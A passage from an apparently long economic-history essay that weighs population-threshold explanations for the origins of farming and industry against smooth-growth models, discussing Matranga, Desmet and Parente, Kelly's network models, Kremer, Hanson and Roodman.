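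To test the theory, Matranga divided the world's land into cells of 3.75 degrees of latitude and longitude and used a climate simulation covering the past 22,000 years in 500-year steps. A regression estimates the chance that people in an otherwise average cell would invent farming during each step. The chance is about 1 in 20,000 with no temperature difference between seasons, 1 in 2,600 with the average difference of 12°C, and 1 in 77 with the largest, 33°C. Seasonal rainfall had no statistically clear effect on invention. Places with stronger seasons also took up farming sooner, whether or not they invented it. In the main results, a difference of 8°C is associated with a start about 1,500 years earlier, although the paper's introduction gives 1,000.

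These estimates rest on only seven inventions of farming. They also come largely from comparing different places, because a regression that followed each place through time could use only the seven that invented farming. They are therefore better evidence about where farming began than about when. When Matranga leaves out places that never took up farming, seasonality no longer clearly predicts invention, though it still predicts when people settled.

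Matranga also checked four predictions in each of the seven regions and found support for 22 of the 28. In all seven, local records such as pollen and lake sediments show that seasonal differences grew before farming began. But people did not always settle and store food before they farmed. In eastern North America they planted crops while still nomadic, and in Mexico some farming came before both settlement and storage.

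Bones also provide some support for the model. Children who starve and then recover can develop marks called Harris lines in their long bones. In five of seven comparisons, farmers had clearly fewer of these lines than earlier nomads. In the central Ohio Valley, the average fell from 11 lines to four when people began to farm, even though they became about three centimetres shorter. They seem to have eaten less overall but gone hungry less often, as the model predicts.

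The theory might also help explain why dense populations of foragers in Australia never turned to farming. Matranga argues that the seasons did not become unusually strong in the southern hemisphere, which delayed farming south of 30°S. But most of Australia lies north of that line, so this is at best part of the explanation.

### Does climate replace the threshold or work through it?

A change in climate can lead to farming by increasing the population until it reaches the threshold, or by lowering the threshold to the current population size. Chu and Xu's model can show both effects for a society with a fertility ratio of 2. The table represents ice-age conditions as a one-third loss in productivity, roughly what Richerson and colleagues suggest for seeds.

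| Conditions | Productivity of foraging | Productivity of farming | Most people foraging could sustain | People needed before farming pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice age, if it harms both | 0.67 | 0.8 | 178 | 278 |
| Ice age, if it harms only farming | 1 | 0.8 | 400 | 625 |
| Holocene | 1 | 1.2 | 400 | 278 |

If the ice age harmed foraging and farming equally, the population grows from 178 when the climate improves and soon passes 278. An archaeologist would find that the population rose just before farming began, and crowding would be the immediate cause. If the ice age harmed only farming, 400 foragers already live there when the climate improves. The threshold falls below 400, so they start farming without any population growth. Low carbon dioxide was probably closer to the first case, because it held back wild plants and crops alike. Unstable weather was closer to the second, because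 foragers could move or switch foods.

In both cases there is a density threshold, but when farming begins depends on the climate. Once the climate improves, population needs at most a few centuries to reach the threshold, a short time compared with the tens of thousands of years that people had spent foraging. The evidence that climate was the main reason for the delay is therefore much better than the evidence that slow population growth was, though it is uncertain which feature of the climate mattered most.

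But a good climate was not enough. Some records suggest that the last warm period before our own, about 127,000 to 117,000 years ago, had a stable stretch nearly as long as the Holocene. There was also more carbon dioxide in the air, yet nobody farmed. Richerson and colleagues think people then lacked the necessary culture and perhaps the mental capacity. If Powell and colleagues are right that complex skills depend on how many people are in contact, population may have mattered at this earlier stage. Tens of thousands of years before the climate became suitable again, there could already have been enough foragers to maintain the skills that farming required. In that case, the 4 million people alive when farming began are only an upper limit on the number it needed.

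## Did industry need enough farmers, and if so why did it start in Britain?

People had farmed in the stable climate of the Holocene for thousands of years before anyone industrialised, so the end of an ice age cannot explain when industry began. The size of the world's farming economy is a more promising explanation, since it grew almost 200-fold in that time. Historians can also test this explanation by comparing countries, because they know roughly the population of each large country in 1700, how many people lived in towns and what they earned.

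One reason industry might need a large population is that more customers can share its fixed cost, as in Chu and Xu's model. Other economists start from competition between firms, the supply of new ideas or contact between towns, and each approach leads to a different threshold.

### From bigger markets to factories

In *The Evolution of Markets and the Revolution of Industry* (2009), Desmet and Parente argue that industry took off once the market for manufactured goods was big enough to support large firms. In their model, farmers slowly get better at growing food, so the land feeds more people and more of them can live in towns and make things. With more customers, the economy supports more kinds of goods, and those goods become closer substitutes. Shoppers then switch more readily when one firm raises its price, so firms have to accept a smaller mark-up over their costs. With a smaller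 mark-up, a firm must sell more to cover its fixed costs. Firms therefore grow, and larger firms gain more from finding a cheaper way to produce.

Suppose a firm pays 100 shillings a year to stay open and 1 shilling for each yard of cloth it makes. If it can charge 1.5 shillings a yard, it breaks even at 200 yards. If competition forces the price down to 1.1 shillings, it has to sell 1,000 yards. Now suppose a machine costs 60 shillings a year and cuts the 1-shilling cost of each yard by a tenth. It would save 20 shillings a year for a firm making 200 yards and 100 shillings for a firm making 1,000, so only the larger firm would buy it.

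In Desmet and Parente's model, the threshold is the size the industrial market must reach before innovation becomes profitable. Farmers matter because they feed the towns. The market keeps growing only because farming keeps improving, and the model takes that improvement as given.

They set the model's parameters to match English data from before 1700 and after 1950, then checked its predictions for the years between. The model closely matched the growth of the economy, the move out of farming, and the rise and fall of population growth. But other models fit much of the same history. In *Why England?*, Voigtländer and Voth (2006) match English population, investment and output from 1700 to 1850 reasonably well with a model that gives larger countries no advantage.

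More direct evidence comes from goods and firms. Desmet and Parente cite a study of 1,610 British patents from 1627 to 1825, in trades such as glass, furniture and watches, which found that over a quarter were for new products or variations on old ones. In the United States in 1850, the average size of woollen firms was 38.7 in densely settled New England, 14.5 in the Mid-Atlantic states and 6.5 elsewhere, and the more densely populated areas industrialised first. In Manchester, the median cotton firm more than tripled its workforce between 1815 and 1841, but the Industrial Revolution was well under way by then. Desmet and Parente found no figures for the size of English firms before it. As evidence for that period, they instead use merchants who supplied materials to rural households and bought the finished goods, and a few large workshops, such as those in Nottingham that employed more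 than forty apprentices in the 1720s.

A larger market also lets people specialise. In a 1995 model by Marvin Goodfriend and John McDermott, specialisation links market size to growth, so the critical quantity is again the size of the market. *Smithian growth in Britain before the Industrial Revolution, 1500-1800* (2025) measures specialisation from people's job titles. By 1800, the division of labour was more than two and a half times as advanced as in the early sixteenth century, mostly because the home market had grown. But early specialisation did not lead to later industrial success.

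This counts against the view that specialisation led to factories, but the national market may still have had to reach a critical size. Once goods could cross the country cheaply, a manufacturer could serve London from a town that had coal or fast streams, even if few specialists had worked there before.

### More people, more ideas and then more schooling

In a well-known model published by Oded Galor and David Weil in 2000, technology improves faster as population grows, because more people have more ideas. Children can learn most of what they need from their parents while techniques change slowly. Once change is fast enough, education becomes worthwhile, because educated people cope better with new techniques. Parents then have fewer children and spend more on teaching each of them, and the educated children produce more ideas.

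The threshold here is a rate of technological change, and population matters because it pushes that rate up. (Michael Kremer's model also has larger populations producing more ideas, but needs no threshold.)

Education probably came too late to explain how industry began. Voigtländer and Voth follow Galor in separating two transitions. In the first, investment in equipment lets incomes rise despite population growth. Education becomes important only in the second. The early cotton mills and steam engines belong to the first transition, so a threshold in education would better explain why growth continued.

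The threshold for investing in education may also be one of income rather than population. In the model in *The Global Industrial Revolution*, which is calibrated to Great Britain from 1400 to 2000, parents invest in their children once slow improvements in traditional work have raised family income far enough above subsistence. In a crowded farming country, extra people could make that income harder to reach.

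### Why not China?

Industry started in Britain even though China had far more people. By the usual estimates, Britain had about 7 million people in 1750 and China had about 200 million. So if a country needed a certain population to industrialize, that threshold was no higher than about 7 million. China had been above that since at least AD 2, when the Han dynasty's census counted nearly 60 million people.

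China had both commerce and technical skill. Under the Song dynasty (960–1279), it had around 100 million people, printed books, paper money and a large iron industry. Edwards (2013) claims in *Economic Revolution* that Song China began an economic revolution nearly a millennium before England, but distinguishes it from the later kind, in which science helped income per person grow fast. Brandt, Ma and Rawski (2013) write in *From Divergence to Convergence* that China under the Qing dynasty was the world's largest national economy before 1800, and that its population tripled in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries with no sign of falling income per person.

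The same problem arises within Europe. France had about four times as many people as England in 1700, and Voigtländer and Voth point out that the richest countries in early modern Europe were usually small.

Desmet and Parente's threshold applies to the market for manufactured goods, so urban population may be a better measure than total population. The table combines round population figures with the urban shares that Voigtländer and Voth use.

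| | Population around 1700 | Share living in towns | People living in towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 5 million | 13.3% | 0.7 million |
| France | 21 million | 9.2% | 1.9 million |
| China | 150 million | 6.0% | 9 million |

England was the most urban of the three, but China still had about thirteen times as many townspeople. Foreign customers did not make up the difference, since by Voigtländer and Voth's figures exports account for only about 22 per cent of the growth in British output between 1750 and 1850, and domestic demand for the rest.

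Perhaps only customers with money to spare should count. In another version of *Why England?*, Voigtländer and Voth argue that industry needed a critical mass of consumers rich enough to buy mass-produced goods. In their 2006 calibration, average consumption in 1700 was about 10 per cent above subsistence in England, 4.5 per cent above it in France and 3 per cent below it in China. People in the model buy manufactures only after they have enough food, so the average English person would buy more than twice as many as the average French person, and the average Chinese person would buy none.

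This answer works better for China than for France. France had four times as many people, so its total market would still have been larger. Even for China, the answer depends on disputed evidence about incomes. Voigtländer and Voth cite research suggesting that English wages were about twice as high as Chinese ones, but China also had many landlords, merchants and officials, and an average doesn't show how much they spent.

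In *The Evolution of Markets and the Revolution of Industry*, Parente and Desmet (2008) attribute England's early start to less regulation and falling trade costs as well as a growing population. This explanation is reasonable, but it implies that population alone was not enough.

The threshold may instead have applied to the whole world. Voigtländer and Voth note that models like Galor and Weil's treat the world as a single economy, so they do not predict that larger countries will industrialise first. On this view, all 700 million or so people alive in the early eighteenth century, including the Chinese, helped to make industry possible, and local conditions determined where it started. Broadberry (2011) describes the choice between analysing the world and analysing particular countries as a continuing source of tension between economic theory and history.

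The idea that the threshold applied to the whole world is more plausible if ideas travelled between continents, and some did. English consumers bought Chinese porcelain and Indian painted cottons, and English manufacturers learned to make substitutes. In the 1750s, India still exported five times as much cotton cloth to Britain as Britain itself exported. Britain may therefore have drawn on the skills of far more than 7 million people. But comparing countries can't test a world threshold, and we have only one world to observe.

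### Do connections matter more than headcount?

The best reply to the China objection is that people add to one another's knowledge only if they are in contact. Kelly (1997), in *The dynamics of Smithian growth*, models a country as a set of local markets joined by transport links. When links are few, each market is isolated and people specialise little. Once the links pass a critical density, the markets merge into one large market and growth speeds up.

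A standard example from the mathematics of networks shows why this can happen suddenly. Suppose that links form at random between a very large number of towns, and that each town has c links on average. Let S be the share of towns in the largest connected cluster. A town is outside that cluster only if none of its links leads into it. On average cS of its links do, so the chance that none does is e^(−cS). Therefore

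S = 1 − e^(−cS)

When c is 1 or less, the only solution is zero. News that starts in one town reaches, on average, at most one new town at each step, so it dies out before crossing a noticeable part of the country. When c is above 1, a large cluster appears and grows quickly.

| Average links per town | Share of towns in the largest cluster |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% |
| 1.1 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 58% |
| 2 | 80% |
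| 3 | 94% |

With 0.9 links per town, the average town belongs to a cluster of about ten towns, whether the country has 1,000 towns or 10,000. With 1.5 links per town, a country of only 100 towns would have about 58 in contact with one another. A small country with good roads could therefore have a larger pool of people learning from each other than a huge country with bad ones.

Real towns are linked mostly to their neighbours. To reflect this, Kelly's *Technological Progress under Learning by Imitation* places 1,024 cities at random on a square and makes knowledge more likely to pass between cities that trade more. Trade increases with population and falls with distance and transport costs. When trade between cities one unit apart rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the share of cities in the largest cluster jumps from 0.1 to 0.8. By Kelly's formula, the average number of links per city rises from about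 1.3 to 2.5. Cities need more links than in the random example because two neighbours of the same city are often neighbours of each other, which makes some links redundant.

In this model, halving transport costs has the same effect on links as doubling the population of every city. So a country can reach the threshold by building canals as well as by growing its population.

Kelly then works out what happens to skills when clusters merge. People learn by copying the most skilled person they know, as in Henrich's model of Tasmania, but their results follow an ordinary bell curve. If learners fall short of their teacher by μ on average, and their results vary by a standard deviation of σ, maintaining a skill takes

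N* = exp[((μ/σ + 0.624) / 1.482)²]

producers in contact with one another. This is 395 when μ/σ is 3, about 17,000 when it is 4 and 1.8 million when it is 5.

In a craft where μ/σ is 4, average skill falls by 0.13σ each generation in an isolated cluster of 10,000 producers. If a hundred such clusters join up, it rises by 0.88σ each generation. Doubling the joined network to 2 million producers adds only another 0.14σ to that gain. Connecting isolated groups can thus turn decline into rapid progress, while further growth in an already connected population helps much less.

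### Was China less connected than Britain?

China had about thirty times as many people as Britain, so it would have had to be split into about thirty separate networks for none to be larger than Britain's. That seems unlikely. The Yangtze delta alone had around 30 million people in the mid-eighteenth century, and boats could reach much of it. Carol Shiue and Wolfgang Keller found in 2007 that grain markets in China and western Europe worked about equally well in the late eighteenth century, although England's worked better than either. Grain can be traded without spreading technical knowledge, so this doesn't settle the matter, but it makes such extreme fragmentation hard to believe.

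Song China was Kelly's own test case. Historians generally agree that a national network of waterways commercialised the economy, and Kelly links the new national market to a surge of innovation. This is some evidence for a network threshold, but crossing it did not lead to industry in China.

Kelly suggests that a country can pass through several such thresholds. Simple techniques may spread when trade is light, while more advanced ones need a larger population or cheaper transport to put enough people in contact. So the Song network might have been enough for better farming and ironworking but not for steam engines. But nobody has measured how much contact steam engines required, and without an independent measure, this reply could be used to explain any country's failure to industrialise.

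Networks can also break up. Kelly attributes the loss of skills after the western Roman Empire fell to war and high taxes, which drove people out of cities. Something similar might have ended the Song surge. But by 1750 China was united again and had twice as many people as it had under the Song.

Innovation increased in eighteenth-century England as turnpikes and canals spread, and patenting rose in areas next to the Erie Canal after it opened in the United States. This suggests that better transport helped inventors learn from each other, but the increases could also have other causes. People tend to build canals where they expect trade to grow, and inventors near a canal may have filed more patents because they could reach more customers.

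*The Globe as a Network* (Delventhal, 2017) applies the idea to the whole world. In this model, the world settles into a Malthusian steady state if transport costs stay above a critical level. If so, ships and roads would have mattered to the start of industry even if the number of farmers had stopped growing.

### When did English growth begin?

A threshold account also has to fit the date. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate productivity in England from wages and population between 1250 and 1870. In a farming country with a fixed amount of land, more workers mean lower wages unless productivity rises. Their simplest equation is

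w = φ + a − αl

where w, a and l are the logarithms of wages, productivity and the number of workers, φ is a constant and α measures how strongly crowding lowers wages. The Black Death, which killed a large part of the population in a short time, gives one estimate of α. With α known, changes in wages that population cannot explain must come from productivity.

From 1300 to 1450, England's population fell by half and wages rose. By 1630, both had returned almost exactly to their 1300 levels, so productivity had hardly changed. After that, wages were higher than the old relationship with population would predict. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity did not grow before 1600, then grew about 2 per cent a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5 per cent a decade from 1810 to 1860.

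This is strong evidence against a simple threshold in England's own population, because England had as many people in 1300 as when growth later began. A threshold in world population is still possible, because the world had more people in 1600 than in 1300. A threshold in connections between people is also possible. The causes that Bouscasse and colleagues consider plausible include the Reformation, the decline of feudalism and the rise of independent small farmers. They also include printing, literacy and international trade, which all put more people in contact with one another's ideas.

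The estimates fit a sudden take-off less well. At 2 per cent a decade, productivity takes 350 years to double, and even at 5 per cent it takes about 140. Growth started slowly and sped up two centuries later. Two modest thresholds could produce that pattern, but so could many gradual improvements. Canals cannot explain the start, because England built most of them in the second half of the eighteenth century.

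Much of the faster growth in output during the Industrial Revolution came from production needing less land. With coal-fired steam power, people could produce energy using less land, so a growing population lowered wages less. If coal made the economy less dependent on land, the shift to industry may not have required the population to reach a critical size.

The date of 1600 is uncertain, partly because the method assumes that wages reflect what an extra worker adds to output. Bouscasse and colleagues find that productivity almost doubled between 1500 and 1850, while an earlier series by the economic historian Gregory Clark shows it no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Other evidence supports Bouscasse and colleagues. *Structural change and economic growth in the British economy* (Wallis, Colson and Chilosi, 2018) uses probate and apprenticeship records to show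 that the share of English workers in farming fell rapidly between the early seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries.

### Wages, coal and skill

Robert Allen, an economic historian, thinks Britain industrialised first because its wages were high and its coal was cheap. Suppose an engine does the work of ten men and burns a ton of coal a day. If a man earns 10 pence a day and coal costs 50 pence a ton, the engine saves its owner 50 pence a day before other costs. If a man earns 4 pence a day and coal costs 100 pence a ton, the owner loses 60 pence a day. People in a country with low wages and expensive coal may be just as inventive, but they have no reason to develop the engine.

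Allen's explanation and the threshold account imply opposite effects of population on industrialisation. In a farming economy, more people usually mean lower wages, which would make labour-saving machines less attractive. In the worked example from Chu and Xu's model, the society that industrialises does so because it is poorer and more crowded than the others. England was comparatively rich, which fits Allen's explanation better. But even in Allen's explanation, inventors needed a large enough industry to sell to, because the cost of developing a machine doesn't depend on how many people use it. Historians also disagree about whether early machinery saved labour on balance.

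The economic historian Joel Mokyr gives more weight to skill and useful knowledge. Voigtländer and Voth draw on his work when they describe British technology as a stream of small improvements, mostly by people whose names no one recorded. Watt's steam engine, for example, was a variation on Newcomen's. Instrument makers, glass-cutters and other highly skilled craftsmen, perhaps no more than 5 per cent of the workforce, made such improvements possible. If half of Britain's 7 million people worked, 5 per cent would be about 175,000 people.

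In Kelly's formula, skill could outweigh population. Formal education and specialisation make techniques easier to copy, which lowers μ/σ. If better training lowered it from 5 to 4, the number of producers needed to maintain a technique would fall from 1.8 million to 17,000, which would more than offset China's thirtyfold advantage in population. Mokyr's explanation is therefore compatible with a threshold, but one that would depend much more on how well craftsmen taught one another than on the number of farmers.

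### Did better institutions make the difference?

Douglass North and Robert Thomas argued that secure property rights encouraged invention in England. Many such accounts emphasise the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which limited the king's power. But Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth began almost a century earlier. Voigtländer and Voth add that English law protected inventions poorly before the nineteenth century and that few inventors made much money from them.

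These objections apply more to patents and the events of 1688 than to institutions in general. Courts, guilds and local tolls affected the cost of trading long before 1688. In Desmet and Parente's simulations, slightly worse institutions, higher barriers to trade or fewer improvements in farming might have delayed industry in England by several centuries. If that is right, institutions could determine when a country reaches the critical market size, and two countries with equal populations could reach it hundreds of years apart.

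### How lucky was Britain?

Voigtländer and Voth simulated the period from 1700 to 1850 a thousand times with random good and bad harvests. In their model, people with money left after buying food spend some of it on manufactures. Manufacturers then use more machines, and a wider range of machines raises productivity. A run of good harvests can start this process, unless population grows fast enough to absorb the gains. English couples married later when times were hard, which kept births down and incomes up.

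The table shows the median results for England, first under its actual conditions and then with one condition changed. The model leaves out services, so the last column shows the share of workers in manufacturing rather than farming.

| England's conditions | Growth in income per person, a year | Workers in manufacturing in 1850 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0.34% | 49.1% |
| Chinese birth rates | −0.15% | 4.6% |
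| Chinese starting incomes | 0.13% | 28.2% |
| No poor relief | 0.33% | 48.4% |

With French conditions, the average share in manufacturing was 36.5 per cent. France had a less than 25 per cent chance of industrialising faster than Britain. China had only a minimal chance, and even its best simulation did worse than any of Britain's. On these results, Britain may have industrialised ahead of France by luck, but not ahead of China.

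The odds for China depend heavily on the birth rate that Voigtländer and Voth assume. It would make the population grow by 4 per cent a year if no one starved, and they take it from the high fertility just before China's modern decline in births. By their figures, the population grew by 0.85 per cent a year between 1700 and 1820. In the model, starvation accounts for the difference, and income per person tends to fall. That is hard to reconcile with the view of Brandt and colleagues that income held up while the population tripled. If Chinese families limited births more than Voigtländer and Voth assume, China's chances were better.

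The simulations also include only one source of luck, the weather. They leave out the chance that a particular inventor has a good idea, so they may understate the role of luck. Voigtländer and Voth deliberately built a model in which a country's size gives it no advantage, so their results show that industry could have begun without a population threshold, but not that population was unimportant.

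In Hanson's version of the scale argument, the chance of a breakthrough is proportional to the size of the economy. Britain had 7 million of the world's roughly 750 million people in 1750. If the chance had depended only on population, Britain would have had about a 1 per cent chance of being first, and China more than 25 per cent. An event with a 1 per cent chance can happen, but any explanation that gives Britain a real advantage, whether from wages, coal, skill or better connections, fits the outcome far better than population alone.

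## Could growth have sped up smoothly, with no thresholds?

Scale could have mattered throughout history without any critical size. If each extra person adds a little to the supply of new ideas, and each new idea lets the world feed more people, growth speeds up continuously. The farming and industrial revolutions would then be periods when it happened to speed up faster than usual. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, modeled this idea and tested it on a million years of population estimates. His model is the strongest rival to the threshold account because it also explains why growth was so slow for so long.

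### How people and ideas multiply each other

In Kremer's model, output Y depends on technology, A, and population, p, while land stays fixed:

Y = Ap^α

Since α is less than 1, each extra worker adds less than the one before, and income per person is Ap^(α−1). In the Malthusian trap, population adjusts until income returns to some fixed level ȳ, so

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

Population therefore grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology.

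Kremer then assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Technology therefore grows at the rate gp, where g measures how inventive each person is. Combining the two steps gives

growth rate of population = gp/(1−α) = cp

where c stands for g/(1−α). In exponential growth this rate is constant, but here it rises in proportion to population. The solution is

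p(t) = p₀ / (1 − cp₀t)

This is a hyperbola. The denominator shrinks to zero after 1/(cp₀) years, when population becomes infinite. Growing from p to 2p takes 1/(2cp) years, so each doubling takes half as long as the last.

Kremer's main estimate of c is about 0.52 percentage points of annual growth for every billion people. At that rate, world population would take about 95 years to grow from 1 billion to 2 billion, and 48 years to grow from 2 billion to 4 billion. In his data, these doublings took about 113 and 44 years.

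Hyperbolic growth in the past doesn't imply that population will ever become infinite. In 1960 the engineer Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and predicted that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a prediction Kremer presumes was a joke. In a fuller version of Kremer's model, population eventually fails to keep up with technology, so incomes rise, and richer families have fewer children. World population growth peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and had slowed to 1.8 per cent by the 1980s.

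One objection is that some very populous countries have produced few inventions. Kremer accepts that poverty may make people less inventive. But he calculates that a larger population would produce fewer ideas in total only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income. And over thousands of years, the Malthusian trap keeps income roughly level anyway.

Ideas may also get harder to find. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, the growth rate of the population p is proportional to roughly p^(2/3) instead of p. Growth then accelerates more slowly, but with any positive power of p, the model's population still reaches infinity in a finite time.

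### Is there a step in the population figures?

Kremer compared population with its later growth over 37 periods between 1 million BC and 1990. He firmly rejected the hypothesis that the two are unrelated, and he got similar results from three other sets of population estimates. Random errors in the figures should make the relationship harder to find, because a population estimate that is too low makes later growth look too fast.

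But the result depends mainly on recent centuries. Ancient growth rates were so low that a model's estimate can be off by a factor of ten and still be within a few hundredths of a percentage point of the actual rate. The table below compares actual growth in some of Kremer's periods with the growth his estimate of c implies, given the population at the start of each period.

| Period | Population at start | Actual growth a year | Growth implied by c |
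|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% | 0.002% |
| 5000–4000 BC | 5 million | 0.034% | 0.003% |
| 4000–3000 BC | 7 million | 0.069% | 0.004% |
| 2000–1000 BC | 27 million | 0.062% | 0.014% |
| AD 1–200 | 170 million | 0.056% | 0.089% |
| 1500–1600 | 425 million | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1960–1970 | 3,019 million | 2.0% | 1.6% |

The hyperbola fits the data well from 1500 onwards and badly before that. Between the first and third rows, growth became 15 times as fast, although population less than doubled. The growth rate then hardly changed for 3,000 years while population rose sevenfold. On these figures, farming looks much more like a step up to a new steady rate than like part of a smooth curve.

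Kremer argues that growth was already speeding up before industry, from 0.037 per cent a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1 to 0.073 per cent between AD 1 and 1600. But by Hanson's dates, farming was still the smaller part of the world economy for the first half of the earlier period. If we start in 4000 BC instead, growth up to AD 1 averages 0.080 per cent, slightly faster than in the 1,600 years that followed.

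Kremer looked for sudden breaks in the relationship. His main test found none at 1800, but he did find one there when he ended the data in 1960, before population growth began to slow. He thinks people may have become more inventive around 1800, or that a group of related inventions may have come together. He also criticizes models with sharp breaks because they rarely predict when the breaks will come and treat most of history as stagnation, even though people invented the wheel, the plough and the compass during that time.

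### Five landmasses cut off by the sea

Kremer's other test compares regions that were cut off from each other, so it does not depend on growth rates. At the end of the ice age, around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world, and the separated regions had almost no contact until after 1492. If they began with similar technology and population density, the largest region had the most people, so it should have had the most ideas and ended up the most densely populated.

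| Landmass | Area (square km) | Population around 1500 | People per square km | Kremer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 million | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (by assumption) |
| Americas | 38 million | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 million | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 68,000 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 680 | none | 0 | not given |

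The landmasses rank in the same order by technology as by size. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had farms, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians were foragers, and Tasmanians had an even smaller toolkit. On Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If size had nothing to do with technology, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24 for the four landmasses that were still inhabited, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

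Kremer adds two less isolated cases. Britain lost its land link to Europe around 5500 BC and fell behind, and immigrants later brought farming and metalworking. Japan also fell behind the Asian mainland after the sea cut it off.

This is good evidence against the view that technology improves at the same pace everywhere regardless of population size. It is weaker evidence about why size mattered, because a larger landmass also has more kinds of wild plants and animals to domesticate, which could have produced the same ranking even if the number of potential inventors made no difference. The comparison also has only five cases. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* finds a similar pattern across ten Pacific societies, but none of them is evidence of what happens at continental scale.

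To choose between smooth growth and thresholds, we need the sizes of the gaps between landmasses as well as their order. Thresholds would produce the same order, since the largest landmass would normally pass one first. Kremer set the parameter c so that his equation gave the right density for the Old World, then used the equation to predict the densities of the other landmasses. Fitting the Old World required a c more than six times as large as his estimate from world population, though he notes that a higher starting population would shrink that discrepancy.

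Kremer's equation correctly predicts that Australia would have a similar population density to Tasmania, despite having over 100 times the area, because a hyperbola is almost flat while populations are small. But it also predicts that the Americas would be only about 1.7 times as densely populated as Australia, and in his figures they were 14 times as dense. Native Americans had taken up farming and Australians had not, so a step at the start of farming would explain the gap. Kremer suggests that farming in the Americas may have been a group of related inventions, each of which made the next easier to find.

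The population estimates are too uncertain to support much more than that. Kremer's figures for Australia (200,000) and the Americas are both at the low end. Williams and colleagues estimate 1.16 million for Australia, which would cut the ratio of American to Australian population density from 14 to 2.4 if the American figure stayed the same. But their work also raises a different problem for the smooth model, because they estimate that Australia's population grew about 40-fold over a period similar to the 11,500 years in which Kremer's equation has it growing by only a tenth. If they are even roughly right, a fairly small and isolated population of foragers grew far faster than the model predicts for a population of that size.

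### A smooth model can contain a threshold

The simplest form of Kremer's model cannot explain why the people of Flinders Island died out, because even a tiny population makes some progress in the model. According to *Discover*'s *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*, the islanders died out mysteriously, so a lack of technology may not be to blame. But Tasmanians probably also lost some skills, which the model does not allow for.

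Kremer suggests in a footnote that technology could decay. If a fraction d of it is lost each year, it grows at the rate gp − d, which is negative whenever population p is below d/g. A group smaller than that loses techniques, can then feed fewer people, and so loses techniques even faster. In a larger group, growth speeds up without limit. This threshold is much like Henrich's threshold for a single skill, applied to technology as a whole. Kremer thinks decay matters for a few small, isolated groups but not for the world.

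Roodman shows how sharp such a threshold can be. He simulated an economy in which technology, capital, population and human capital all depend on one another and all wear out. In one run, the inputs other than population started at 0.03107, and the economy sank into permanent poverty. In another they started at 0.03117, about a third of one per cent higher, and after a very long period of near-stagnation the economy exploded. (He chose the second starting point so that the explosion would come around 1800.)

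A smooth account can include an enabling scale, but only as a threshold for growth to start at all. After that, the economy needs no further thresholds for farming or industry.

### Which curve fits world product better?

Hanson fitted sums of steadily growing terms and hyperbolas to the same 54 estimates of world product. A sum of four terms had an average error of 1.8 per cent, and his blended version with three terms had an average error of 1.7 per cent. The best hyperbola had an average error of 10 per cent and became infinite in 2004.

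The better fit of steady regimes is weaker evidence for them than it looks, because the hyperbola has fewer numbers to adjust. A sum of four terms has eight, a size and a growth rate for each term, and the blended version also has eight. A hyperbola of this kind has three. With only 54 data points, five extra numbers should improve the fit whichever account is true.

The errors also seem too small. In a later version of the paper, Hanson (2000) notes that they are smaller than the average uncertainty in the estimates themselves, so the curve may be fitting the compilers' assumptions. The 1.8 per cent also seems too low to be an ordinary percentage error. The population series behind his data has 190 million people in both AD 200 and AD 400, but his farming term grows by about 17 per cent between those dates, so it must miss at least one of the two figures by about 8 per cent. Perhaps he averaged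 the squared errors of the logarithms, which is what he minimised. If so, 1.8 per cent would mean a typical error of about 13 per cent, and 10 per cent would mean about 32 per cent. The regimes would still fit better, but less closely than they appear to.

Roodman has a more basic objection to comparisons like this. Researchers who fit a curve to historical data usually treat each gap between the curve and the data as independent of the others, but shocks can have lasting effects. If a plague kills a third of the population in 1350, there are fewer people to have ideas in 1450, and the economy may stay below its old path for centuries. Someone fitting a curve would count each later estimate as a new failure of the theory, even though a single plague caused all the gaps. Without an explicit model of how errors arise and build up, we cannot say how large a gap counts against either account.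 Kremer does better by predicting growth from one date to the next, but Roodman argues that even he adds randomness afterwards, without working out how a shock in one decade changes later decades.

Roodman's own model puts chance into growth at every moment:

growth rate of y = sy^B + δ + random shocks

Here y is world product, s measures how strongly output feeds back into growth, and δ allows for decay. If B is 0, the average growth rate is constant. If B is 1, the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy, as in Kremer's simple model. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, using data since 10,000 BC. Each doubling of world product would then raise the growth rate by about 46 per cent, so the next doubling would take roughly two-thirds as long as the last.

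Most observations fall near the middle of the range that the fitted model predicts. But if we start the model from world product in 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047. Roodman does not expect that to happen, but he takes the projection as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the steady growth of the past two centuries suggests.

Roodman refitted the model at each date using only earlier data, to see what it would have predicted. World product was surprisingly high throughout the first century of the Industrial Revolution and has been surprisingly low since 1960. If growth were a smooth curve plus random shocks, high and low surprises should be mixed together. A step up to a new regime, followed by fairly steady growth, would produce these long runs.

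The model also works less well for the distant past. When Roodman includes data back to 1 million BC, the best fit gives humanity only about a 2 per cent chance of ever taking off. He suggests that something may have changed when people developed language, perhaps 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. He prefers to start the data in 10,000 BC, so even this model of smooth growth works best with one break.

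But Roodman tested his model against growth at a single constant rate, not against a series of regimes. A fair comparison would give Hanson's regimes the same kind of lasting shocks and penalise them for their extra parameters. Until someone does that, we can learn little about which account is true from how closely either one fits the data.

### Are the early figures good enough to decide?

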